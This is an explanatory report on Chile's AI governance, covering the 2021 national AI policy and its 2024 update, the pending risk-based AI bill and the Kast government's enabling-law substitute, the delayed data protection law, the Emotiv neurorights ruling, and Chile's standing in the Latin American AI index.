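# Chile's AI policy, its AI bill and its claim to lead Latin America

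## Chile's AI policy and the laws that already apply to AI

Chile has had a national AI policy since 2021 but has no general AI law. The policy sets goals for ministries and places no duties on companies. Companies and public bodies that use AI must follow the Constitution and laws on personal data, cybersecurity, health and research, none of which was written mainly with AI in mind.

A government bill that would sort uses of AI by risk (the AI bill) has been before Congress since May 2024. The government of President José Antonio Kast, in office since March 2026, wants to replace the bill with a law that permits AI without prior authorisation. Chileans also disagree about whether their country leads Latin America in AI and whether the data centres it attracts are worth the water they use.

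### Who decides

The President and the Ministry of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation (the Science Ministry) can make AI policy by decree, without a vote in Congress. A later President can undo it by another decree. The official gazette, the Diario Oficial, published the current text as *Aprueba actualización de la “Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial”* (2025).

A law is harder to make and to undo. Both the Chamber of Deputies and the Senate have to pass it. Only the President may propose a bill that creates a public agency or new spending, so legislators who want an AI regulator need the President to propose it. The President can also attach an "urgency" to a bill, which requires the chamber to deal with it within days or weeks.

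In the Senate, the AI bill is before the Comisión de Desafíos del Futuro, Ciencia, Tecnología e Innovación (the Senate Future Committee). The committee was working on AI well before there was a bill. It gathered an expert group in 2019 and backed that year's diagnosis that Chile urgently needed a national AI policy. In 2023 it convened a working group of more than 120 specialists on how to legislate, and the Science Ministry drew on the group's report when it revised the policy.

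The committee also helps organize Congreso Futuro, a yearly festival where scientists and thinkers give public talks. Guido Girardi, a physician who sat in the Senate until 2022, helped start the festival in 2011 and was for years the committee's best-known member. The festival has no formal power, but it helps explain why senators on the committee took up AI and brain technology early.

### The 2021 policy

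Preparation of the policy began in 2019, when an advisory body, the National Council of Innovation for Development, proposed five areas for action: talent and jobs, technological capital, social capital, a more modern state, and an ethical and regulatory framework. Chile also signed up to the AI recommendations of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. An expert committee met in 2020, the ministry held two public consultations, and the government of President Sebastián Piñera approved the policy by decree in September 2021.

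Chile's AI policy has three parts, or "axes". The first, enabling factors, covers the trained people, networks, computing power and usable data needed to build or run AI. The second, development and adoption, covers research and the use of AI by companies and the state. The third, governance and ethics, covers regulation and the effects of AI on people. Science minister Andrés Couve presented the policy at the Cerro Calán observatory, along with an action plan that, according to Radio Antillanca, had 70 priority actions and 185 initiatives over ten years.

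Some of this happened. In the 2024 text, the ministry lists developments since 2021: the national AI research centre CENIA, a second research centre on the social side of AI, doctoral scholarships aimed at AI, the start of 5G networks, and the country's first doctorate in AI. Most of these belong to the first axis, and a few, such as 5G, would probably have come without a policy. On the second axis, the ministry described adoption by both companies and the state as low and far from what the policy needed, and said reliable figures on use were scarce. The goal of matching the OECD average in research also looks remote. Chile spent 0.33% of its GDP on research and development in 2020, against an OECD average of 2.74%.

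### What the 2024 update changed

President Gabriel Boric's government revised the policy because, the ministry said, AI had advanced so fast. It kept the three axes and the end date of 2031, and put most of the new material into the third axis, governance and ethics. A table in the ministry's edition, Gobierno de Chile's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), marks 15 of the 34 objectives as new, 14 of them in that axis. International cooperation, the environment, inclusion, children and cultural heritage are new themes. The existing section on work gained three new objectives, including a review of labour law to protect workers from technological change.

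There was also considerable continuity in the people involved. The 2021 action plan, Ministerio de Ciencia's *Plan de Acción Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, lists Aisén Etcheverry, then at the national research agency, as a member of the expert committee. Three years later she presented the update as minister, and three other members of that committee advised her on it.

The policy's objective on regulation is worded differently in its two published versions, and the difference matters for the present dispute. The ministry's edition aims to build "regulatory certainties" about AI systems, while the gazette, which has the legal text, aims to build a comprehensive regulatory framework ("marco regulatorio integral"). A government that prefers light rules could accept the first wording, but the second is much closer to the AI bill that Boric's ministers sent to Congress. The versions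 also set different goals for women's participation in the AI industry. The ministry's edition aims to bring it up to the OECD average, while the gazette text aims to move towards equal participation, without a numerical target.

The specific promises are in an action plan separate from the decree. When Etcheverry presented it in May 2024, the plan had 177 actions, 100 of them due before Boric left office, and 14 ministries were to monitor progress biannually, according to Marca Chile's *With more than 100 actions committed to by 2026, Minister of Science* (2024). The actions include an inventory of AI infrastructure, guidelines to protect children, a study of AI's effects on the creative industries, and ethical standards for publishing health databases, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con más de 100 acciones comprometidas para 2026 ministra de ciencia presenta* (2024).

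It is unclear how many of the hundred actions the ministries had finished when Boric's term ended in March 2026. Some of the larger legal goals advanced. Congress passed a new personal data law in 2024, and the government submitted the AI bill in the same month it released the plan. But many of the objectives begin with verbs like "promote" and "foster", and a ministry can report such an action as done after holding a seminar and publishing a document. Even a complete count of finished actions would therefore be limited evidence of the policy's effect.

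### The policy under Kast

The policy formally runs to 2031, but it is less clear what the Kast government is doing with it. In August 2026 the Science Ministry set out six axes of its own for 2026–2030 and announced a new AI bill (Arriaza, 2026, *Ministerio de Ciencia fija seis ejes para 2026-2030 y prepara nuevo proyecto*). The minister, Ximena Lincolao, said then that Chile had to create with AI and not just consume it. That goal fits the first two axes of the old policy reasonably well.

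Kast's government breaks with Boric's over the third. Lincolao called Boric's bill "incongruent" and too close to European law, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). In a September interview with the newspaper El Mercurio, republished as Grupo de Diarios América's *Es importante que Chile cree tecnología; si no, solo vamos a estar*, she described the choice between responsible AI and innovation as a false dilemma and asked for "enabling laws". She also argued that those who create a technology are better placed to govern it because they know its risks better. That is a reason to build AI in Chile, but it does little for people affected by systems built elsewhere. Most Chilean users are in that position and, by her own account of the region, will be for some time.

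The government has probably left the decree in place and is working from its own priorities. This makes no legal difference to companies, since the policy never bound them.

### What UNESCO's assessment found

Chile was the first country to complete UNESCO's readiness assessment (RAM), which evaluates how prepared a country is to apply UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. It covers five dimensions: legal and regulatory, social and cultural, economic, scientific and educational, and technical and infrastructural. It produces a diagnosis and recommendations about laws and institutions. It does not rank countries, so finishing first is not a measure of how well Chile did.

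The work ran from June to September 2023, and more than 300 people joined the discussions. The ministry included favourable infrastructure findings in the policy. Chile had 133 mobile subscriptions per 100 people, at least 3G coverage for 98% of the population, an average download speed of about 229 megabits per second, and 15 data centres. The policy also cites the assessment and CENIA's regional index as evidence of a shortage of people with AI skills. The ministry qualified the connectivity figures by noting a gap between city and countryside and, from the index, a lack of high-performance computing under national control.

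UNESCO's assessment supplied figures like these for the policy update, and its meetings also served as the first round of public participation. An online consultation on the governance axis followed between January and March 2024, with 640 participants. The gazette text lists the assessment among the reasons for the new objectives but does not link any specific objective to a specific finding, so it is unclear how much UNESCO's work changed the 2024 policy.

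### Personal data

Chile's closest equivalent to a legal rule on AI that makes decisions about people is article 8 bis of Law 21.719, the 2024 data protection law, which overhauls a 1999 statute and is not yet in force. The article gives people the right to object to, and not to be subject to, decisions based on automated processing of their personal data, including profiling, if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them significantly. An ordinary example would be a lender's software rejecting a loan application.

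There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person gave express consent beforehand, or another law allows the decision and provides safeguards. Even then, the organisation must take steps to secure the person's rights to an explanation, to human intervention, to express their view and to ask for a review.

Fines go up to 5,000 UTM for minor breaches, 10,000 for serious ones and 20,000 for very serious ones. The UTM is Chile's inflation-indexed unit for fines and taxes. It was worth 72,802 pesos in December 2026, which makes 20,000 UTM about 1.46 billion pesos. Repeat offenders can face three times as much, and for larger companies that reoffend, the ceiling can instead be 2% or 4% of annual revenue. The 1999 law, which applies in the meantime, caps fines at 50 UTM, or about 3.6 million pesos. It has no equivalent of article 8 bis and no dedicated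 regulator.

The new data protection law was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. It first needed a regulator, the Data Protection Agency, which was supposed to be operating by 1 June but did not exist by then. In August, *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales* (Marusic, 2026) reported that associations of large companies had since asked for a delay, arguing that nobody could be certain what the law required until the Agency existed.

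The government proposed delaying the data protection law by a full year. According to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026), it said it wanted to give companies and public bodies more time to adapt and to let the Agency issue its rules, without changing the duties themselves. Felipe Harboe, a former senator, suggested to the Senate's constitution committee that Congress phase the law in and keep its substantive rules in force. Congress chose a single new start date, 15 October 2027. The Senate passed the bill by a wide margin in late October, according to El Tipógrafo's *Postergan hasta 2027 vigencia de Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026), and the Chamber gave it final approval in mid-November.

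Marcelo Drago, who heads an association of data protection professionals, argued against a long delay to the data law in Cooperativa's *Experto criticó retraso de Ley de Datos* (2026). He mainly blamed the state, which could have appointed the Agency's council quickly and had not. He would have accepted a delay of six months at most. A longer one, he said, rewards those who did not prepare over those who spent two years and considerable money preparing. His members sell that preparation, so he has an interest in the matter, but he seems right that the state is mainly responsible. The companies' complaint about uncertainty was fair, and the uncertainty came from delayed appointments that only the President and the Senate could make.

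Whether the extra ten and a half months help depends on those appointments. *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026), a column in El Mostrador, argued that the delay makes sense only if the authorities use it to name the council, set up the Agency and publish its guidance on time. The Agency had still not been set up in mid-November, according to 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026). The postponement bill enlarges the Agency's council from three members to five, with staggered terms, and provides for their early appointment, according to El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales hasta octubre* (2026). Each member still needs the President's nomination and the votes of two thirds of the Senate, so government and opposition must agree.

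The gap already matters in practice. In November the Science Ministry's memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, raised doubts about whether it involved handing over personal data held by the state (CNN Chile, *Tras tensiones en el Ministerio de Ciencia*, 2026). For now the Transparency Council oversees how state agencies treat personal data, but its main work is access to public information and it has little power to punish misuse of data.

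### Cybersecurity

Chile's 2024 cybersecurity framework law (Law 21.663) created a National Cybersecurity Agency and requires providers of essential services, such as electricity, banking and health care, to protect their systems and report serious incidents. It has no special rules for AI, so these providers have the same duties for their AI systems as for their other software.

### Neurorights and the Emotiv case

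In October 2021 Chile amended article 19 of its Constitution to require that scientific and technological development serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. The amendment also directs the legislature to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Supporters call such protections "neurorights". Girardi was one of the amendment's main promoters in the Senate.

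He then became the first to use it against a company. Emotiv, a San Francisco firm, sells a headset called Insight that records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Girardi bought one, opened an account and accepted the terms. Emotiv stored his recordings in its cloud, and he could not export them without a paid licence. He filed a constitutional protection action, a fast procedure that lets anyone ask a court to stop a violation of certain basic rights. He complained that the company's handling of his brain data exposed him to hacking, resale and reuse he had not agreed to. Emotiv replied that its terms were clear, that he had consented, and that it used only anonymised data for research.

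The Santiago Court of Appeals ruled against Girardi. In August 2023 the Supreme Court reversed that decision and found violations of the constitutional guarantees of privacy and of mental and physical integrity. It rejected the consent argument because Chile's statute on research with human beings requires a person's prior and express consent to research, and a customer does not give that by accepting terms of use to operate a device. Anonymising the data did not make up for the missing consent. The judges also held that the state should examine a new technology of this kind before it goes on sale. They ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and told the public health institute and the customs service to review the device.

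The ruling is good evidence that a Chilean court can act against a foreign technology company fairly quickly and without an AI law, but it is weak evidence for much else. Under the Civil Code a judgment binds only the parties to the case, so Emotiv had to delete the plaintiff's recordings, but other customers gained nothing directly. The plaintiff had campaigned for the amendment he relied on, so this was close to a test case. The court also relied heavily on the 2006 research statute, so it is hard to know whether he would have lost without the amendment. Someone rejected for a job by software would have no brain data to cite and would have to base a claim on privacy or equality before the law.

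### The state's own algorithms

Public bodies' use of AI is governed mostly by guidance rather than law. The best public record of the systems they use is a register of public algorithms kept by GobLab, a public-sector innovation laboratory at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez. It has dozens of entries on automated systems in state agencies. Each entry identifies the agency and the system's purpose, plus any further detail the researchers could obtain. Systems that an agency has never mentioned in public can easily be missing from the register, so it gives only a minimum count. Its coverage is also uneven because agencies differ in how much they disclose.

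The same laboratory runs Algoritmos Éticos, a project with funding from the Inter-American Development Bank's innovation arm and Chile's research agency. It has written guides and tested tools with nine public and private organisations. Its director, María Paz Hermosilla, sat on the expert committee for the 2024 policy.

These ideas come closest to being binding in public procurement. ChileCompra, the state purchasing agency, has standard tender terms for data science and AI projects, with requirements on matters such as privacy, transparency and discrimination. A supplier must meet these requirements once they are in its contract. They don't cover software that an agency writes itself or free chatbots that officials use.

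That last case is closer to what the government had in mind in its 2023 circular on AI tools in the public sector. Under the circular, officials should keep people at the centre, be open about their use of AI and take care with personal data. In 2024 the Transparency Council added recommendations on what agencies should publish about their automated systems, but agencies can ignore these without breaking a rule. Citizens can still file a request under the transparency law to ask how a system works, but they have to know that the system exists.

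## The AI bill and the two alternatives to it

Kast's government wants to replace Boric's risk-based bill with a permissive law. Three academics at the Catholic University want no general AI law, and would instead amend the laws on sectors such as health and banking where AI exposes a gap. Their proposal is not before Congress.

### How the bill reached the Senate

A group of deputies began the process in April 2023 with a 15-article motion. According to Facultad de Medicina UC's *Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), it would have set up a national AI commission under the Science Ministry that could authorise or prohibit AI systems and would keep a register of the authorised ones. Boric's government sent its own bill in May 2024, and Congress merged the two. The government's text has no such commission, and a company could sell a high-risk system without asking permission if it followed the rules.

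The Chamber's science committee heard more than 35 people and organisations, and the government amended its own bill five times. By December 2025 the Chamber had passed a much shorter version. *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025) counts 32 permanent articles in the original bill and 18 in the final version, though the bill as filed has only 31. Deputies also removed a technical council that would have proposed the list of high-risk uses. Its members would have been officials, academics, and representatives of industry and civil society.

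Legislators also removed a copyright exception that would have let anyone copy published works for statistical analysis, including AI training, without paying or asking the owner. They first narrowed it to non-profit research, then dropped it after the committee unanimously rejected it, according to SCD (2026), the Chilean musicians' royalty society. SCD gave this account while opposing a similar article that resurfaced in 2026.

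The Senate's Future Committee waited for the substitute amendment that Kast's government had announced. It had not arrived by early November 2026, so the committee voted on the existing bill and unanimously approved it in general, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026). A vote in general accepts the idea of legislating and leaves the articles for later. The committee set a provisional deadline of 4 December for amendments, and the government filed its substitute that day. The full Senate does not appear to have voted yet. The committee's unanimous vote is weak evidence of support for risk tiers, since the senators knew the government meant to replace the text.

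### Risk tiers

Boric and his science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, sent Congress a bill with four tiers (Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República*, 2024).

- Unacceptable risk: the bill bans these uses. Examples are subliminal manipulation that damages someone's health, social scoring that leads to unjustified discrimination, and facial recognition databases built by scraping faces from the internet. It also bans software that infers people's emotions at work or in school.
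- High risk: uses with a significant risk of harm to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or consumers. The 2024 text leaves the actual list to a later regulation. The Senate's description of the bill, as CNN Chile reported it, mentions education, employment, health and public order.
- Limited risk: uses that could mildly mislead people, such as a customer service chatbot. Companies should try to make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine.
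- No evident risk: everything else, such as a spam filter. The bill's general principles apply here, but no specific duties.

A high-risk system would need risk assessments throughout its life, suitable training data, technical documentation and a log of events. It would have to be accurate and secure, produce output its users can understand, and allow a trained person to supervise it. An operator whose system broke these rules would have to fix it, switch it off or withdraw it. Small companies could get lighter standards.

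The Data Protection Agency would enforce these rules. Fines would be capped at 5,000 UTM for breaking the transparency rules on limited-risk systems, 10,000 for breaking the high-risk rules and 20,000 for using a banned system, the same three ceilings as in the data protection law. Anyone harmed could also sue the operator.

The bill allows for sandboxes, in which a public body supervises tests of a new system before it reaches the market. A company that followed the agreed plan in good faith would be exempt from administrative fines but would still have to compensate anyone it harmed.

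Boric's government argued that the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI systems strain traditional regulation. This is the best reason to impose duties before harm occurs. People whom software has wrongly turned down often have no way to find out, so a regulator that waits for complaints will miss many cases. CCS's *Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), a slide deck on the Santiago Chamber of Commerce's site, gives the ministry's other reasons, which were that AI use was growing in critical sectors, that companies would innovate with more confidence under clear rules, and that Chile should match international standards.

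The bill has gaps in its protection of rights. It bans live facial recognition in public places but exempts police and prosecutors, who are the most likely to want it. It also requires only an effort to tell people when they are using a chatbot.

Industry made the opposite complaint. Amazon told the deputies that the unacceptable and high-risk categories were too broad and could clash with existing laws. ALAI, a Latin American association of internet companies, predicted heavy paperwork and legal uncertainty, especially over risk categories and civil liability. Both have an interest in lighter rules. But Amunátegui and colleagues report that the Transparency Council, a public body with no commercial interest, also warned against regulating too much or too early.

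### An enabling framework law

The substitute amendment of 4 December would let people develop, use and adopt AI without prior authorisation. It focuses on the state's own role and leaves penalties to sector and general laws, according to Olmos and Rivera (2026), in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*. Lincolao, the science minister, said it enshrines the freedom to innovate.

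Her case is mostly about what Chile loses by holding back. She wanted to enable development, testing and experimentation at every level, and warned that a country that only observes is "a passenger" (Cooperativa, *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA*, 2026). In an interview with Gómez (*Ximena Lincolao*, 2026), she said that the conversation could not have a tone of fear because fear paralyses. She also accepted there that AI will increase unemployment, and is relying on training to deal with it. There is also a reasonable argument for leaving penalties to other laws, since discrimination and fraud are already illegal whichever tool someone uses, and a second set of penalties could add confusion.

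The phrase "without prior authorisation" overstates the contrast with Boric's 2024 bill, which does not require authorisation, although the deputies' 2023 motion would have. The main difference is that the amendment would not subject companies to risk tiers or AI-specific fines.

Experts consulted in September for *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (Corvalán, 2026) said the challenge would be to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. Whether the amendment does this for private companies depends almost entirely on the other laws. For public bodies, it also depends on who can sanction an agency that ignores its duties.

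The government itself was divided over an earlier draft, which offered technology firms 100% accelerated depreciation. Normally a company deducts the cost of equipment from its taxable profit over several years. A firm that buys servers for 1,000 million pesos and writes them off evenly over five years deducts 200 million a year. Under the draft it could deduct the full 1,000 million at once. The firm pays most of the postponed tax later, when it has nothing left to deduct, but the Treasury collects less in the meantime.

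The finance ministry, the President's advisers and Segpres, the ministry that manages the government's bills, raised technical, legal and fiscal objections to the draft, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). They seem to have won for now, since the amendment leaves tax incentives and the use of copyrighted works for later debate. Only the President can propose tax changes in Chile, so senators could not add the tax break on their own.

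### Sector-by-sector regulation

The legal scholars Carlos Amunátegui and Matías Aránguiz and the mathematician Alejandro Jara argue that a framework law for AI makes no more sense than one for electricity or mathematics. AI is a general-purpose technology, and its dangers depend on where people use it. A chatbot that answers customers raises questions of consumer law, while one that assists in surgery raises questions of medical liability. They say a general law on top of the rules for banks or hospitals would add costs and disputes over which regulator is in charge.

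Their alternative is to amend specific laws and let existing regulators supervise AI in their own fields. The consumer agency has already issued guidance on AI, and the financial regulator has consulted on rules for automated investment advice and algorithmic trading.

The three academics want to replace risk tiers with technical standards for how developers build models, covering both public and private systems. They note, for instance, that the bill has no safeguard against someone manipulating the data used to develop a system, a gap they consider especially serious. But an organization would have to write these standards and check that developers follow them. If the standards cover every model, that organization would probably look much like the general AI regulator the academics want to avoid.

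They are stricter about the state. An agency would have to register its systems and have an audit report before spending money on one, and people would have a right to understandable reasons for decisions about them. For private disputes, they would keep the ordinary rule that the victim proves fault, damage and the link between them, with occasional presumptions of fault in sector laws. This protects companies from open-ended liability, but it makes a claim hard to prove when the evidence is inside the company's software. Their partial answer is that a general law, if Chile insists on one, should focus on creating evidence in advance for a court to weigh. The bill's documentation and logging rules would create some of that evidence.

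The deepfake bill is an example of single-issue legislation. It creates a right to "digital integrity" and puts duties on platforms and content creators. The Chamber approved it in general in July with 128 votes, according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026). The right covers a person's image, body and voice, and heirs could act against an unauthorised AI recreation of someone who has died, according to Inversor Latam's *La Cámara de Diputados de Chile aprobó un proyecto de ley* (August 2026). The Chamber can therefore agree quickly on a narrow problem, but deepfakes are a fairly easy case because they are visible and hardly anyone defends them. Biased software in a bank or a personnel department is less likely to attract the same attention.

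### An employer screens job applicants

Suppose a company in Santiago uses AI to rank 2,000 job applications and reject the bottom 1,900, and the software marks down women with career gaps.

Under risk tiers, hiring would probably be on the high-risk list, given the Senate's description. If so, the company and its software supplier would have to assess the risks, keep records and make sure that a trained person could supervise the system, but they would not need approval. If the software also inferred emotions from video interviews, the ban on doing so in workplaces might apply, depending on whether an applicant counts as being in one. The Data Protection Agency could fine the company up to 10,000 UTM, or about 728 million pesos, for breaking the rules, but not for the discriminatory result itself. A company that followed the rules and still discriminated might therefore avoid a fine, though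 a rejected woman could sue for damages.

The enabling framework law would not require the company to get permission before using the software. Any duties and penalties it faced would come from other laws. Chile's 2012 anti-discrimination law, as passed, lets a judge annul a discriminatory act and fine those responsible between 5 and 50 UTM. The bill's ceiling for high-risk systems is 200 times that maximum. From October 2027, the data protection law would add much larger fines and rights to an explanation and human review.

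Sector-by-sector regulation would give the same result at first, because nothing would change until Congress amended labour law. After that, the labour authorities could require companies to test such software and penalise those that did not. General technical standards would apply to the model itself. A public employer would need an audit before buying the system.

The tiers protect this applicant best on paper, mainly because they would give someone else a reason to examine the software. Under the other two approaches, she has to suspect discrimination first, unless an official happens to check.

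### Can the law class risk in advance?

Amunátegui and colleagues argue that nobody can classify risk by function now that one general model can do many things. The same model might draft a birthday message and rank job applicants.

Article 5 of the bill classifies *uses* of AI systems, so the birthday message and the ranking would fall into different tiers. The academics' objection would be strong against a law that put models into tiers, but their chatbot example is a good argument for classifying uses. They also criticise the EU for presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations, but Boric's bill has no such threshold.

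A narrower version of the objection does succeed. Many of the high-risk duties concern a system's design, such as building in event logs. An employer who pastes CVs into a general chatbot is using it for a high-risk purpose but cannot redesign it, and the chatbot's maker may never have meant it for hiring. The bill mentions "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and provides for suppliers to help when a system breaks the rules, but it does not clearly divide the duties between the employer and the chatbot's maker. A regulation could fix this, and the 2024 text already leaves the content of the duties to a regulation. That keeps the law flexible but means nobody can know the cost of compliance when Congress votes.

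The list of uses would also need updating. The technical council was to propose a new list at least every two years, and the Chamber removed the council from the bill. The Chamber was right to worry about adding another body, but someone still has to propose updates to the list.

### What other countries' experience shows

The European Union's AI Act inspired Boric's bill, and the Act's problems are a large part of the case against the bill. The European Commission wrote the first draft of the Act in 2021 without foreseeing generative AI, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

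This is decent evidence that detailed duties are hard to put into practice, even for a bloc with far more regulators than Chile. Little can be concluded from it about whether such duties slow innovation or protect people, because the high-risk rules have had so little time to do either. The academics cite Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, in which he warned that overlapping rules could shut European companies out of early advances in AI. He made that forecast before most of the Act applied.

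Chile also has a smaller market than Europe, so a foreign company might skip it to avoid special rules. But if Chile's rules resemble Europe's, a company that already complies there has less extra work to do. The academics add that Europe built its AI rules on top of mature data protection and cybersecurity laws, which Chile lacks. This seems to be one of their better points. It supports getting the data protection law working first, especially because the AI bill relies on the same Agency.

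The government looked to the United States and Singapore for its alternative, according to T13. Neither country is quite a model for a general enabling law. The US has no comprehensive federal AI law, but states and cities have their own rules. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, which is more than the amendment appears to require of the Santiago employer. Singapore has relied on voluntary frameworks and on rules for finance and personal data.

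Japan's 2025 law is closer. It sets principles and distributes responsibilities without classifying risks, and Amunátegui and colleagues consider this model favourable to developing and adopting AI. Japan first reviewed its existing laws to find where AI caused serious problems, and changed some of them, including copyright law. A law that leaves penalties to other laws needs that kind of review, or it may point to penalties that are tiny or don't exist. Regulating one application at a time need not mean light rules. China has no single AI law, but it has binding rules on generative AI and on labelling its output.

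### Can existing law carry the penalties?

For now, existing law can do so only weakly, at least in the hiring example. Fines under the old data law and the anti-discrimination law are equally low, and a large company would barely notice them. Going to court, as in the Emotiv case, takes a determined plaintiff who knows what the company is doing.

The postponement of the data protection law to October 2027 makes this worse, but an AI law passed during 2027 would not fill the gap. Under the 2024 text, it would take effect on the first working day of the year after its publication, so it would start in January 2028, after the data protection law. The academics also point out that the bill gives the Agency broad new tasks without a clear increase in its budget.

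The AI bill is therefore best compared with existing law as it will stand from late 2027, when that law will be considerably stronger. Besides giving rights to people facing automated decisions, the data protection law will require an organisation to carry out an impact assessment before it systematically profiles people in ways that have significant legal effects on them. That could cover much of what the AI bill would require of the Santiago employer, with fines on the same scale.

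A data law would still do little about an AI system that is dangerous without using personal data, such as one that controls industrial machinery. It is also unclear how much human involvement exempts a decision from the rules on automated decisions, and many employers will have a person approve the software's ranking. The enabling framework law is a defensible choice if the Agency starts on time and Congress fills these gaps in other laws. Otherwise, many people harmed by AI would have rights that are expensive to enforce against companies with little to lose.

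## Whether Chile leads Latin America in AI

Chile has ranked first in the main regional AI index in all four editions since 2023. Its lead over Brazil is small, and Brazil has far more computing power and spends more on research. Chile is probably the region's best all-rounder, but that is a weaker claim than saying it leads the region in AI.

### How the regional index works

Most claims that Chile leads rest on the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA). CENIA, Chile's national AI research centre, produces it with ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for the region. The 2026 edition covers 20 countries and turns 126 subindicators into a score out of 100, according to Canal-AR's *ILIA 2026* (2026). The subindicators belong to three dimensions, which Soto, Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025*, describe for the previous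 edition:

- Enabling factors: infrastructure, data and human talent.
- Research, development and adoption: academic research, innovation, and use of AI by companies and the public.
- Governance: strategy and institutions, regulation, and participation in international bodies.

The dimensions do not count equally. In 2026 Argentina scored 52.7 for enabling factors, 48.4 for research, development and adoption, and 70.3 for governance, with a total of 55.6. Equal weights would give 57.1. Weights of 40%, 35% and 25% give the published total:

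0.40 × 52.7 + 0.35 × 48.4 + 0.25 × 70.3 = 55.6

A few combinations that are more lopsided also fit, but these are probably the weights. If so, 12 extra points for governance would add 3 points to a country's total, which is the entire gap between Chile and Brazil in 2026. Governance is also probably the cheapest dimension to improve, since publishing a strategy costs much less than building a supercomputer.

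In the 2026 edition of CENIA and ECLAC's index, Chile scored 71.4, Brazil 68.4 and Uruguay 67.0. They are the only "pioneers", the index's name for countries with more than 60 points. Colombia is fourth with 56.8. Chile's lead over Brazil is less secure than the three countries' lead over the rest. In the previous edition, Chile scored 70.56 and Brazil 67.39, according to Ekos' *Ecuador se ubica en la mitad baja del ranking regional*. Small changes from year to year mean little, because CENIA and ECLAC add and modify subindicators between editions.

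### Where Chile is ahead and where it is behind

Chile does well on several enabling factors. In the 2025 edition of ILIA, it led the region in data availability, with 66 points against 56.33 for Mexico in second place. *Chile lidera índice regional de IA*, an article on the index's website about an earlier edition, also puts Chile first in infrastructure, connectivity and talent.

Chile's lead does not extend to computing power. Brazil has 92% of the region's processing capacity, as the headline of El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026) pointed out. Brazil still comes second in the index because there are many other subindicators and some are adjusted for population, which is a fair way to compare countries of very different sizes. But Chile does not stand out in computing power per person either. In the 2025 edition, Uruguay and Colombia stood out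 per person for GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing.

Chile's research is the best evidence that it has real AI capability as well as good policy documents. Total researcher numbers favour the big countries, with Brazil and Mexico having 68% of the region's active AI researchers.

Counts like these are a poor measure of quality, though. Only seven countries in the region take part in the top international AI conferences, and Chile and Brazil dominate. This is a strong result for Chile, which has about 20 million people, while Brazil has more than 200 million.

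Chile achieves this with little spending on research and development. Brazil leads the region at 1.19% of GDP, according to TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026). Chile spends about 0.4%, and only 10.4% of its companies innovate, according to *Lineamientos de política para el sistema de innovación chileno* (2026) by LyD, a free-market think tank in Santiago. LyD also found that universities pass little technology on to companies. That fits the earlier ILIA finding that Chile was below the regional average in patents and innovative solutions.

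Whether Chile leads in AI adoption depends on whether the measure is use by companies or by consumers. Uruguay leads among large, medium and small companies. For consumer use, Combs (2026), in *Singapore, Chile and UAE lead in AI adoption, study finds*, reported that Chile was among the top three countries in the world. But most of those consumers presumably use American apps, so the ranking is weak evidence that Chile can build AI itself.

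In governance, Soto and colleagues group Chile with Brazil and Uruguay as countries with consolidated strategies. In a March 2026 report, the Science Ministry (MinCiencia) credits the 2021 policy with making Chile a regional leader in preparing for AI. But 85% of the countries in the 2026 index have a strategy, so having one no longer sets a country apart. Only Brazil and Colombia have a budget for theirs.

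Some of Chile's other early advantages are also becoming common. In the 2025 edition, 8 of 19 countries had a doctoral programme in AI, and a year later, 14 of 20 did.

Chile has good researchers and relatively open data, but its policy is underfunded. Its bigger weakness is in turning research into products and getting companies to use it. The usual criticism, that Chile leads in policy more than in capability, is therefore only partly right.

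### An index made by a Chilean centre

CENIA has an interest in the result, since a high score for Chile reflects well on it as the country's AI centre. Antonia Moreno, the index's executive secretary, is also CENIA's head of public advocacy. According to Cooperativa's *Vanguardia chilena en IA bajo examen* (2026), she highlighted Chile's lead when the 2026 edition came out, though she pointed to gaps in education compared with Singapore. CEPAL's *ILIA 2025*, the main report of the previous edition, presents CENIA's own language model as a success story.

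In the foreword to the 2025 method volume, CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto, and the index's executive director, Rodrigo Durán, complain that the region often puts regulatory debates first and that these could hold back useful technology. That opinion is reasonable, but it is awkward for CENIA because it also scores countries on regulation.

ECLAC's involvement partly answers this. The commission is based in Santiago but belongs to governments across the region, and three of the seven coordinators of the method volume work at ECLAC. The European Union paid for the volume, which has an annex explaining how the team fills in missing data, weights the dimensions and corrects earlier scores, so critics can check the work. Outside organisations such as LinkedIn and GitHub also helped.

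ECLAC's name on the index does not mean that the UN endorses the ranking. ECLAC's *ILIA 2025* (2025) states that CENIA prepared the index in collaboration with ECLAC. The English edition, *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026), carries a notice that it had no formal editorial review and that the opinions are the authors' own.

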